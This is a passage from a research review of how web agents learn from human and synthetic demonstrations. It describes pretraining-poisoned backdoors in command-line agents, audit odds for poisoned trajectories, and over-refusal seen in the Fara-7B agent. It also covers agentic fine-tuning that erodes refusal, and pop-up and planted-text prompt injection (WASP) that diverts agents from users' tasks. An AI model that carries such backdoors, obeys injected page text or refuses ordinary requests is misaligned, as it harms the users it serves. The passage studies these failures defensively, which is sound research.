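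Clean demonstrations may also fail to repair a model that was poisoned earlier. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by corrupting 0.1% of the general text on which they trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The backdoor survived when they turned the models into command-line agents using clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was text that occurs naturally in users' requests, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string planted in the task. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. Hu and colleagues doubt that filtering can solve the problem, since a filter would have to catch nearly all the poisoned text, and they think checking an agent's actions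 before they run is more practical.

### What a random audit can find

Suppose that 250 of 100,000 trajectories are bad and an auditor reads 1,000 chosen at random. Each one has a 99.75% chance of being good, so the chance of missing all the bad ones is

0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08,

or about 8%. A 92% chance of finding something may seem reassuring. But the auditor should expect to find only two or three, which leaves about 247 in the data, more than twice the number that took over the agents on τ-Bench.

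Auditing trajectories at random removes bad ones only in proportion to the share of the dataset auditors read. To cut the number of bad trajectories from 250 to 100, they would have to read around 60,000 trajectories. Lù and colleagues' reviewers took 15 minutes per item when they checked the swapped recordings. At that pace, reading 60,000 would take 15,000 hours, though shorter tasks would go faster. If the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays roughly fixed, an audit of a given size is less likely to find any of them as the dataset grows. With 250 bad trajectories in a million, an audit of 1,000 misses all of them 78% of the time.

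The 8% also assumes that the auditor recognises every bad trajectory they read. If auditors recognise half of them, the chance of finding nothing rises to 29%, and if they recognise one in five, it is 61%. Auditors are likely to miss some because a screen recording shows them what a person would see, while the model may be learning from a text outline that includes things the page does not display. The bad step can also look routine. Sending a customer's details to another service might be theft or normal business, and as Boisvert and colleagues point out, the action alone rarely shows which. The auditor has to know what the user asked for and follow the whole task.

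Finding one poisoned recording helps much more if the developer can trace where it came from. *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a robotics project, keeps a record for every sample of who or what labelled it, whether anyone reviewed it, why it was rejected and what was corrected. With similar records, the developer of a web agent could pull everything from the same contributor or batch. In AgentNet, the students inside the project uploaded 130 recordings each on average, so 250 bad trajectories could come from two people, and finding one could lead the developer to most of the rest. The search gets harder if the attacker spread the work over many accounts. It would also miss poison from a web page that honest collectors visited, unless the records list the pages as well as the people.

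## What an agent learns by imitating people

Recordings that pass their checks become training data, usually for behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to predict the demonstrator's next action. The model learns to operate websites quite well this way, but it learns less about safety than one might expect from imitating a careful person.

### The objective

In slightly different notation, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the objective as

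*π̂* = argmin (*π* ∈ Π) Σᵢ Σₜ log [ 1 / *π*(*a*ᵢₜ | *x*ᵢₜ) ].

- *i* counts the recordings, from 1 to *n*, and *t* counts the steps in each one, from 1 to *T*.
- *x*ᵢₜ is what the model has to go on at that step, which for a web agent means the user's request, the page and the history so far.
- *a*ᵢₜ is what the demonstrator did there.
- *π* is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here it is the model with one particular setting of its weights.
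- Π is the set of policies that training can choose from, and *π̂* is the one with the lowest total.

The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the demonstrator's action. It is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.11 for 90%, and 4.6 for 1%.

The formula includes only the probability of the demonstrated action. Suppose the demonstrator in the customer-record task clicks "Submit" and the model gives that click a probability of 98%. The penalty is 0.02 whether the other 2% goes to a harmless "Save draft" button or to "Reset all". A wrong surname in a form also counts the same as a wrong recipient on an email, because the recording doesn't show how bad each mistake would be. Training on demonstrations can make "Reset all" unlikely by making "Submit" likely, but it doesn't penalize "Reset all" more than any other wrong action.

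### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent departs from what the demonstrator would have done in 1% of steps, and a task takes 20 steps, roughly the average length of a human demonstration in *MolmoWeb*. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run with none is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so about 18% of runs contain at least one. At 121 steps, the median length in AgentHorizon, only about 30% of runs are free of errors.

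Those figures assume that the error rate stays at 1% after a mistake, which is optimistic. Suppose the agent opens the record of the customer listed just below the right one. The demonstrators always opened the right record, so the agent has never seen anyone go back from a wrong one, and it may fill in the form there. Each further action can take it to pages even less like its training data, a problem known as compounding error.

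Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Their bound is

*J*(*π̂*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *T*²*ε*,

where *π*\* is the demonstrator's policy and *J* is the expected total cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. The error rate *ε* is the chance that the agent picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator meets. The bound needs no assumption that the agent can recover, and some problems do reach quadratic growth in *T*.

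The bound grows with the square of *T* because an agent can make a mistake at any of *T* steps, and each mistake can spoil up to *T* steps. With *T* = 20 and *ε* = 0.01, the bound allows up to 4 extra bad steps per run. If every step from the first mistake onwards is bad, a direct calculation gives an average of about 2 bad steps per run. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be 0.2.

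### Asking the demonstrator again

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing situations. Their method, DAgger (dataset aggregation), trains a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and then lets that policy act. For each situation the policy reaches, the expert gives the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these answers to the old data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the cycle. After enough rounds, the data include the page for the wrong customer and the expert's advice to go back.

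The guarantee for the best policy found is

*J*(*π̂*) ≤ *J*(*π*\*) + *uTε*_N + *O*(1).

Here *ε*_N is the error rate of the best single policy in hindsight, measured over the situations from all *N* rounds, and *O*(1) is a term that does not grow with the length of the task. The quantity *u* is the most one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the expert takes over right afterwards. If *u* stays small, doubling the length of a task doubles the main term instead of quadrupling it. The proof assumes an expert available throughout, plenty of data in each round, and a number of rounds that grows roughly with *uT*. It also assumes a strongly convex training loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which large neural networks generally do not have.

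On the web, *u* depends on whether someone can undo the mistake. Retyping a surname takes a step or two, so *u* is small. If the agent has emailed a customer's details to a stranger, an expert who takes over can do very little, and *u* may be as large as *T*, which makes the bound quadratic again. The method's guarantee is therefore weakest where the harm is permanent. The half-trained agent also needs somewhere to make its mistakes. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no harm, but a web agent would need copies of websites or a person ready to stop it. The new situations the agent learns from are also ones it reaches by itself, which differ from those an attacker would choose.

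### A less gloomy bound

For years the quadratic bound suggested that plain behaviour cloning was a poor choice for long tasks. Foster and colleagues showed that this is partly an effect of how the older analysis measures error. When training minimises the logarithmic penalty above and the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*

*J*(*π*\*) − *J*(*π̂*) ≤ 8*R* log(2|Π|/*δ*) / *n*.

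*J* now stands for reward instead of cost, so the left side is how much worse the agent does than the demonstrator. *R* is the largest total reward a run can receive, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and *n* is the number of recordings. The number of steps, *T*, no longer appears in the bound. If the reward is a single point for a finished task, *R* is 1, and longer tasks need no more recordings than short ones. If every step can give a point, *R* equals *T*, and the bound grows in proportion to the length rather than its square.

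In the proof, the agent's loss is at most *R* times the chance that it departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run, and training on more recordings lowers that chance. This is consistent with the 82% example. With a fixed 1% error per step, 18% of 20-step runs contain a departure, so the agent loses at most 18% of tasks. The older bound takes the error per step as given, while the newer one shows how far *n* complete recordings can reduce the error for the whole run.

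Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, no method can improve on this growth with task length, even one that keeps asking the expert what to do, as DAgger does. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's relative performance stayed the same or improved slightly as runs got longer.

Some of the assumptions fit web demonstrations badly. One is that Π contains a policy that matches the demonstrator exactly, which may fail because a person can act on something the agent cannot observe, such as a remembered phone call or a logo missing from the page's text outline. The second assumption, that the same weights serve every step, does hold for language models. The third, that the demonstrator always acts the same way, is false for a dataset like OpenCUA's with hundreds of annotators. For variable demonstrators, the guaranteed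 error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that such mismatches may explain why questioning the expert often helps in practice.

Imitation learning theory bounds the gap between the agent and the demonstrator, but it does not require the demonstrator to be good. An agent that perfectly imitates someone who accepts every pre-ticked box will accept them all too.

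### From demonstrations to preferences

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI built an early web agent by training versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands at first, so people recorded about 6,000 demonstrations, and the team used behaviour cloning to train the model to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. Imitation alone was unlikely to produce answers much better than the demonstrators', so the team also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person saw two answers to the same question, each with its sources, and chose the better one or called a tie.

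A reward model learned to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the scores translate into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Nakano and colleagues used the reward model's scores in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the agent answers a question up to 64 times and the reward model picks the highest-scoring answer. Reinforcement learning changes the agent's weights to make high scores more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation model. People preferred the best of 64 answers to the plain imitation model's answer 68% of the time, and the reinforcement learning model's answer 58% of the time. The largest model with best-of-64 won 56% of comparisons against the human demonstrators' answers, counting ties as half.

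WebGPT, now a historical system, could read pages but not fill in forms, so its browsing could do little direct damage. Raters compared finished answers and sources, and training used only their overall verdict. That was reasonable for a question-answering tool, but if an agent has access to a customer database, rating only the final result would miss harm done along the way, just as checking only the final state does.

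Developers now often follow imitation with reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts at tasks, as Hu and colleagues did with their command-line agents. The 2025 technical report on UI-TARS-2, an agent for graphical interfaces, centres on reinforcement learning over many steps. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains an agent on situations that its own actions produce, but it uses a reward instead of an expert's advice. Its effect on safety depends on what earns the reward. Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned agents kept leaking data when they were rewarded for finishing tasks.

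### MolmoWeb's human and synthetic recordings

*MolmoWeb* directly compares human and machine-made recordings, which is rare. The project, led by the Allen Institute for AI, trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to work from screenshots, using imitation alone, without reinforcement learning.

Snorkel AI, a data company, managed the crowdworkers who made the human recordings. The workers' tasks came partly from templates that the researchers wrote and partly from language models. Most tasks were checklists of small steps, such as going to a pharmacy's website, searching for coffee, filtering by brand and opening the most relevant product. The workers ticked off each step in the recording tool and gave a final answer. If a step was impossible, they recorded their best attempt and a note explaining the problem. Another person reviewed each recording, and workers revised or repeated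 the ones that failed. The ticks marked where each step ended, so software could also cut the recordings into short demonstrations of single skills.

Most of the synthetic recordings came from agents that ran on Gemini 3 Flash and read a text outline of each page. Some of these agents worked alone, and a judge model discarded their failures. Others had a planner that set subgoals and a verifier that checked them. A script produced a smaller set of recordings by following links through a map of each website, and a language model then wrote a plausible request for each route.

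| Training data | Trajectories | Average steps | Share of training mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 36,000 | 20.8 | 18% |
| Single skills cut from human demonstrations | 116,000 | 6.8 | 5% |
| Agent working alone | 70,000 | 11.4 | 35% |
| Agent with planner and verifier | 35,000 | 12.5 | 18% |
| Single skills performed by an agent | 5,500 | 12.4 | 2% |
| Scripted link-following | 16,000 | 9.5 | 2% |
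| Questions about screenshots and elements to locate | – | – | 20% |

The final 8-billion-parameter agent completed 78.2% of tasks on WebVoyager and 35.3% on Online-Mind2Web, two benchmarks that use live websites. The researchers trained models on a slightly earlier version of the collection to see what the human data contributed. They also ran a controlled test comparing 2,700 recordings from people with 2,700 from agents following the same instructions.

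| Training trajectories | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 human | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| 106,000 synthetic | 67.8% | 22.0% |
| Both together | 68.5% | 21.4% |
| 2,700 human, matched tasks | 35.4% | 9.0% |
| 2,700 synthetic, matched tasks | 53.0% | 16.8% |

Adding the human recordings to the synthetic ones made almost no difference. The first two rows are not a fair comparison, since there were almost four times as many synthetic recordings, but the synthetic data was still clearly better in the matched test, which removed that advantage. Oddly, training on the 2,700 human recordings gave better results on WebVoyager than training on the 28,000 in the other experiment, so the rest of the set-up probably matters a lot too.

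The researchers suggest that people explore more, especially on unfamiliar sites, and that their detours make the recordings longer and noisier. People also scroll by varying amounts, while the agents always scroll by one screen. The agents have the advantage of reading the page's outline, which gives them information that a glance at the screen may not.

This evidence is about finishing tasks, and the benchmarks do not score safety. Behaviour that is noise for finishing tasks may be useful for safety. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) labelled recordings of people and agents doing the same computer tasks. The agents resembled people more in their general methods than in their individual clicks, but they made fewer corrections, fewer attempts to get help and fewer recoveries from trouble. Some of the human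 detours in MolmoWeb may be these behaviours. The comparison cannot separate detours caused by confusion from those caused by caution, and direct, successful runs contain few examples of either.

MolmoWeb's agents sometimes go back after a wrong turn, but they can also get stuck clicking the same spot or scrolling repeatedly. Repeated attempts help a great deal. Given four attempts, the larger agent succeeded at least once on 94.7% of WebVoyager tasks and 60.5% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that reinforcement learning could improve single attempts. Running a task four times is harmless when the agent is looking up a price, but it could place duplicate orders when the agent is buying something.

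### Stopping, asking and declining

A demonstrator can show an agent how to stop before a purchase, ask the user a question or decline a request, as they would any other action. MolmoWeb's agents can already do these things by sending the user a message, but it is harder to show them when to send one.

Declining a harmful request is the easiest case, because the reason to decline is usually in the request itself, which the agent sees at the first step. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes a web agent whose training mix of 1.8 million samples included a small number of refusals. The developers found that very few refusals were enough, and that with more of them the model began to refuse ordinary questions, such as a request for the best sushi restaurant in New York. An agent trained on too many refusals apparently learns that declining is usually the right response.

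Its successor, *Fara-1.5* (2026), trained on two kinds of refusal. The first pairs an instruction with an unrelated screenshot, so the right response is to say that the task cannot be done. For the second, a language model rewrote the harmful tasks in a test set, WebTailBench-Refusals, with new wording and circumstances. This was meant to teach the agent to recognise a harmful request by its nature instead of by particular phrases. Because the training tasks cover the same categories as the test set, a good score on it would be weak evidence that the agent can recognise unfamiliar kinds of harm. Software and language models assembled both kinds of example, so they are not evidence about recordings of people declining tasks.

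Whether an agent should stop before a purchase depends on whether the user has authorised it. MolmoWeb's list of skills includes adding a product to the cart, but its instructions for generating tasks ruled out logins, addresses and card details. A demonstration may therefore end at the cart because the task ended there, without the demonstrator having to decide whether to pay. An agent trained on many such recordings could learn to stop at the cart every time. It would then fail to complete orders that users had authorised, and the habit would not prevent unauthorised purchases on sites with one-click buying, which skips the cart. To teach an agent when to pay, a dataset would need matched recordings of similar checkout pages, in which the demonstrator pays if the user has authorised it and stops otherwise.

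Learning when to ask the user is harder still, because the right moment depends on what the agent does not know. A demonstrator who cannot tell which of two customers named Smith the user meant will ask. An agent that imitates demonstrators learns to ask where people were unsure, but it may be unsure in different situations. It may already have the answer in an earlier message, or it may confidently misread a page that any person would find clear. One of MolmoWeb's synthetic task generators did include a category for vague requests that need clarification, but the benchmarks score task completion, so they do not show whether the agents learned to ask. Operator's 92% confirmation rate on risky actions does measure whether an agent asks, but it does not show how much of that behaviour came from demonstrations.

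### Harmless training can weaken refusal

Developers usually build web agents from chat models that have already learned to refuse harmful requests. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still refuse such requests after training on ordinary agent tasks. They fine-tuned three open models on recorded web navigation, with no deliberately harmful examples, then tested the models on 165 ordinary tasks from WebArena-Lite and 63 harmful ones from their own benchmark, WebDojo.

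| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

All three models completed far more harmful tasks after the training. On the web tasks, only Llama refused less often than before, although Hahm and colleagues describe the change as a loss of refusal. The other two had hardly refused anything before the training and refused slightly more afterwards. They completed more harmful tasks mostly because they had become better at using a browser. The share of harmful tasks that Qwen neither refused nor completed, for example, fell from 83% to 30%.

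The evidence that models lose refusals is stronger in a parallel experiment on writing code, where the refusal rate fell in all five models tested. It fell from 19.9% to 3.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only from 40.1% to 37.0% for GPT-4o-mini. These models are now small or old, so the results are mainly evidence that the effect exists. The study also did not compare human recordings with synthetic ones.

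One likely reason agent training reduces refusals is that its examples teach a model to begin its response by carrying out the task. The original Llama began every refusal of a WebDojo task with "I cannot", and this training makes such an opening unlikely. Hahm and colleagues tested this explanation by starting the fine-tuned model's responses with "I can't". The model then refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

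Prefix Injection Guard (PING), a proposed remedy, adds text to the start of the agent's responses. To find that text, a language model generates five candidates in each of 20 rounds. The software scores each candidate by how often the agent refuses harmful tasks and how often it completes ordinary ones, and the best candidates guide the next round. On web tasks, PING raised refusals by 68 percentage points on average and lowered success on ordinary tasks by 1.8%. Llama refused 79.4% of WebDojo's harmful tasks with PING, compared with 14.3% when the same kind of search was used to find text to add to the end of the user's request.

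The large effect of a few words suggests that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests and has mainly lost the habit of refusing them. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful text, its refusals on WebDojo rose from 0% to 95.9%. On code tasks, however, Llama with PING still refused only 35.6% of harmful requests, or 39.1% with a guard model added. The researchers also chose the openings for web tasks using 14 tasks from WebDojo, the same benchmark they used for the final test, so PING may work less well on other harmful requests. PING is designed for harmful requests, not for harmless ones that lead to a hostile page.

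Removing bad steps from the training data may not prevent this sort of damage. In experiments reported in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), a language model prompted to behave badly generated recordings of agent tasks. Models trained on these recordings picked up a tendency to misbehave even when the researchers had first filtered out the harmful actions. Without such prompting, the result still depended on which model had written the data. Every fine-tuned model, including those trained on harmless data, also scored worse by similar amounts on tests of hazardous knowledge, bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but not on a standard test of general knowledge.

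Recordings of people might avoid the part of this problem that comes from the model generating the data, but these experiments did not include any. The human recordings in use today also contain model-written text. In both OpenCUA and MolmoWeb, the clicks came from people, and a language model later wrote the reasoning for them.

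## Why ordinary demonstrations do not protect against hostile pages

Demonstrators almost always record their tasks on honest pages. There are four reasons to doubt that an agent can learn from such recordings to resist a hostile one. First, hostile pages are so rare in the data that failing on them barely changes the measured error. Second, the recorded actions are consistent both with obeying the page and with serving the user. Third, the agent may read text that the demonstrator could not see. Fourth, a recording does not show what the demonstrator noticed and rejected.

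These reasons follow fairly directly from how behaviour cloning works. The experimental evidence for them is weaker, because the best-known attacks on web agents targeted general-purpose models that the researchers had only prompted.

### Failures on rare pages barely change the average

Developers can test a cloned agent on recorded steps that they kept out of training. The resulting error rate is an average over the pages that demonstrators happened to visit, whereas an attacker picks the pages. Let *d*(*x*) be the share of recorded steps that show a page of type *x*, *q*(*x*) the share of steps on which an attacker shows the agent such a page, and *ℓ*(*x*) the chance that the agent acts wrongly there. The error on recorded pages is

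*ε* = Σₓ *d*(*x*) *ℓ*(*x*),

and the error on the attacker's pages is

Σₓ *q*(*x*) *ℓ*(*x*) ≤ *C* · *ε*, where *C* = maxₓ *q*(*x*) / *d*(*x*).

*C* is the largest ratio between how often the attacker uses a type of page and how often the recordings contain it, *d*(*x*). If the recordings contain no examples of a type of page the attacker uses, *d*(*x*) is 0 for that type and *C* has no upper limit, so a low *ε* doesn't guarantee anything.

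Suppose 1 in 10,000 training steps involves a page with a planted notice, and the agent obeys the notice every time. These failures would raise its measured error from, say, 1.00% to 1.01%, a difference nobody is likely to investigate. But an attacker who always shows the agent such a page would succeed every time.

For this attacker *C* is 10,000. A developer would need an average error rate of no more than five in a million steps to guarantee, from that average alone, that the agent fails on at most 5% of these pages. Measuring such a low rate would also be hard. If one step in 10,000 showed a planted notice, about 42 of AgentNet's roughly 420,000 steps would show one, and a test set of 5,000 steps would have a 61% chance of containing none.

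The theory of imitation learning doesn't remove the problem. Foster and colleagues' bound covers whole runs, and DAgger adds pages an agent reaches through compounding error to the training data. But both assume that websites behave as they did when people recorded the demonstrations, which is no longer true once an attacker changes a website.

Agents can still succeed without a guarantee. Prices and dates change constantly, so almost every live page is new if the formula is taken literally, yet agents cope with most honest pages because they resemble recorded ones. But unlike an honest site, which changes without regard to the agent, an attacker can keep looking for a change that the agent handles badly.

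An experiment with robots shows how much this choice can matter. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked robot-arm controllers trained on human demonstrations with five behaviour-cloning methods. They added a fixed pattern to the camera images, changing each pixel by at most a sixteenth of its range. The table gives the controllers' success rates without and with the attack.

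| Method | Lift a cube | Move a can | Fit a nut on a rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion Policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BET | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

Random patterns within the same limit left Diffusion Policy at 100%, 99% and 96% on the three tasks. The demonstrations contained neither kind of pattern, but only the chosen one ruined the policy's performance. Implicit behaviour cloning withstood the attack well when lifting the cube, but it could hardly do the other two tasks even without an attack.

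The attackers in the table had full access to each controller's weights, and their patterns contained no instructions, so these attacks differ considerably from a notice on a web page. The study shows that a controller can succeed almost every time in ordinary scenes and still fail almost every time in scenes that an attacker picks. It doesn't show that cloning causes this fragility, because Kalra and colleagues had no comparison with controllers trained in another way, and image classifiers have a similar weakness.

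### Two rules that fit the same recordings

Web pages are full of instructions, such as to accept cookies, correct a highlighted field or continue to checkout. Demonstrators usually follow them, and rightly so, because that is how people get things done on a website. If the instruction on the customer-record page is to press "Submit" to save the changes, the demonstrator presses it.

An agent could learn from this to do what the page asks. It could also learn to do what the user asked and follow the page only where that helps. The click is the same under either rule, so the recording can't tell them apart. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

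P(user rule | data) / P(page rule | data) = P(user rule) / P(page rule) × Πₜ P(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ, user rule) / P(*a*ₜ | *x*ₜ, page rule).

The left side is the odds in favour of the user rule after seeing the recordings. Each step multiplies the earlier odds by how much better the user rule predicted the recorded action. When the rules make the same prediction, the factor is 1, so even a hundred thousand such steps leave the odds unchanged. Neural networks don't literally carry out this calculation, but the behaviour-cloning penalty also gives the same score to rules that make the same predictions.

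In real recordings, people close newsletter offers and skip advertisements, so a rule of obeying everything on the page would fit the recordings badly. But a rule of obeying everything except advertisements and newsletter offers would fit quite well, and an agent that had learned it could still obey a planted notice that didn't look like either.

Researchers call a broader form of this problem causal confusion. A model learns to rely on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but did not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from camera images showing both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can predict the driver's braking very well from the light, but when it drives, it brakes only if the light is already on. A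 model whose images leave out the dashboard has to respond to pedestrians instead, and it drives better.

Something similar has happened in a driving simulator. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study that compared a model given the car's past positions with one that was not. The model with the history predicted held-out actions better, with a perplexity (a measure of surprise, where lower is better) of 0.834 against 0.989, but it drove about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions. In their own experiments, de Haan and colleagues added a marker showing the previous action to simple control tasks and Atari games. With the marker, the model for Pong predicted held-out actions more accurately but played worse.

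*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that those environments were simplified and had a misleading cue deliberately added. It studies a more common case, in which a model that sees its own history learns to repeat the previous action. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe the same general pattern, in which a model has low error on recorded data but performs poorly in use.

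An instruction on a web page could play a part similar to the brake light's. A site's designer writes "press Submit to save" because visitors who have edited a record usually want to save it, and the demonstrator presses "Submit" for the same reason. An agent that treats the sentence as the reason for the click will make no errors on such recordings. The comparison is imperfect, because a page's instruction sometimes is why a person clicks, as when a site requires them to confirm that they have read its terms. None of these studies tested a web agent, so their results only make it plausible that one would confuse the page's instructions with the user's wishes.

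The remedy is to separate the cues. De Haan and colleagues note that if a state has *n* features, each of which may or may not affect the expert, there are 2*ⁿ* possible explanations of the expert's actions, or 1,024 for ten features. They train one network to represent all the explanations, then test them either by asking the expert about situations where they predict different actions or by trying them out and measuring the reward. Trying them out found the true causes in two simple control tasks within tens of episodes. Asking the expert also worked on those tasks but not on the Atari games, perhaps because agreeing with an expert is an imperfect substitute for playing well.

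For the customer-record task, the equivalent test is to show the demonstrator a notice that conflicts with the user's request and see what they do. Pfrommer and colleagues change the starting state instead of questioning the expert. On a website, that might mean recording the same task with and without the notice. More recordings of the page without the notice would not help.

### Text the demonstrator never saw

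An agent may read text that the demonstrator does not see, because a page's outline or HTML can include descriptions that the browser does not display. On an honest site these descriptions are usually helpful, such as the name of a button that appears on screen only as an icon. The agent can learn from recordings to rely on them, although the demonstrator never had to decide whether they were trustworthy.

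Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, measured how much text not displayed on screen contributed to one attack. They inserted deceptive pop-ups into two test environments, OSWorld (computer tasks) and VisualWebArena (websites). Some agents received a text description of the pop-up as well as the image. When this description was blank instead of deceptive, the share of steps on which the agent clicked the pop-up fell from 91.8% to 68.1% on OSWorld and from 62.1% to 42.9% on VisualWebArena.

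The hidden text made the attack stronger, but most of the effect remained without it. GPT-4-Turbo also clicked the pop-up on 93.3% of steps on OSWorld when it received only screenshots, which show roughly what a person would see. Giving the agent the same view as the demonstrator removes one problem, but the agent may still judge what it sees very differently.

The mismatch can also produce good training examples. If a page contains a hidden command and the demonstrator completes the task normally, the recording shows the right response to a command the demonstrator never read. But the agent can learn from this only if the demonstrator visits such a page and the agent's training input includes the hidden text. There is no reason to expect ordinary recordings to contain many such examples.

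### Caution leaves few traces

As in the customer-record example, a recording of someone ignoring a visible notice doesn't show whether they recognised a trick or overlooked the notice. Someone who recognised the trick would probably also resist a reworded notice on another site, while someone who overlooked the notice might obey a more prominent one. The behaviour-cloning objective contains only the action, so it doesn't reward the agent for learning the reason behind it.

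Careful people also record fewer hostile pages. If they skip a search result with a strange address and finish the task on another site, the dataset gains a normal recording but no example of a hostile page. In the coverage formula, their caution lowers *d*(*x*) for the pages an attacker would use.

When a language model adds reasoning to a recording afterwards, it can only guess why the demonstrator acted as they did. It might write, for example, that the demonstrator ignored the notice because it was unrelated to the request. Developers could instead ask demonstrators which parts of a page they distrusted and why, but this would make each recording more expensive, and people can't report on what they didn't notice.

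### Attacks on prompted agents

The pop-up study by Zhang and colleagues is the best-known early evidence that web agents fall for things people would usually ignore. They tested agents built on GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long superseded, using 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up on 86% of the steps where it appeared, and their task success rate fell by almost half. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups reduced the clicks by no more than a quarter.

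The 86% figure is a share of steps, not tasks. Clicking the pop-up had no effect, and it could appear again at the next step, so a single task could add many clicks to the total. The attacker in the main experiment knew what the user had asked for. When the attacker had to guess, the share of steps with a click fell to 53.9% for GPT-4-Turbo with screenshots alone, 34.4% for the same model with page text added, and 8.0% for GPT-4o on VisualWebArena.

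Zhang and colleagues say they studied general-purpose models, not models fine-tuned on recordings of people or agents using graphical interfaces. Their result therefore can't show whether training on demonstrations makes an agent more or less likely to click.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker more realistic powers. It used working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code, and the attacker could post only what an ordinary user could. The 84 test cases combined 21 attacker goals, two simple user tasks and two styles of planted text. The goals included deleting the user's project and changing the email address on their account.

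The benchmark counts two kinds of attack success. A partial success means the agent turned away from the user's task at some point, according to a judge model that read its reasoning and actions. A full success means the attacker achieved their goal, based on fixed rules applied to the final state of the website.

| Agent | Partial success | Full success | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
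| GPT-4o, page outline | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| The same, warned about instructions on pages | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o, outline and labelled screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| o1, page outline, set-up A | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| o1, page outline, set-up B | 58.3% | 15.5% | 66.7% |

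(The two o1 set-ups differ in whether the description of the agent's abilities was in the system message or the developer message.)

Attacks divert agents from their tasks much more often than they get agents to complete the attacker's goal. In set-up A, o1 turned away from its task in 72 of the 84 cases and completed the attacker's goal in 14. The first GPT-4o agent turned away in 27 and completed the goal in one. Evtimov and colleagues labelled the steps of another GPT-4o agent by hand and found that it often began to follow the planted text, then got lost or returned to its original task, which they call "security by incompetence". This is a weak defence, and it gets weaker as agents get better at using websites.

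In set-up A, o1 completed the user's task in 59 of the 84 cases (last column). It had turned away from that task in 72, so it must have done both in at least 47. A filter that keeps recordings in which the user's task was completed would have kept all of those runs.

These attackers also knew the user's task. When attackers did not know it, their partial success rate fell from 50.0% to 32.1% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 22.6% to 7.1% against GPT-4o. Both agents had been warned about instructions on pages in these tests. The warnings alone had helped GPT-4o a good deal but Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly at all.

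WASP also used general-purpose models as its web agents, prompting them without fine-tuning. The models' developers may have originally trained them on demonstrations, but neither study varied this.

| Study | System under attack | Training on demonstrations in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Web and desktop agents | None; the researchers prompted existing models |
| Evtimov and colleagues | Web agents | None; the researchers prompted existing models |
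| Kalra and colleagues | Robot arms | Behaviour cloning from human demonstrations |

### The missing before-and-after test

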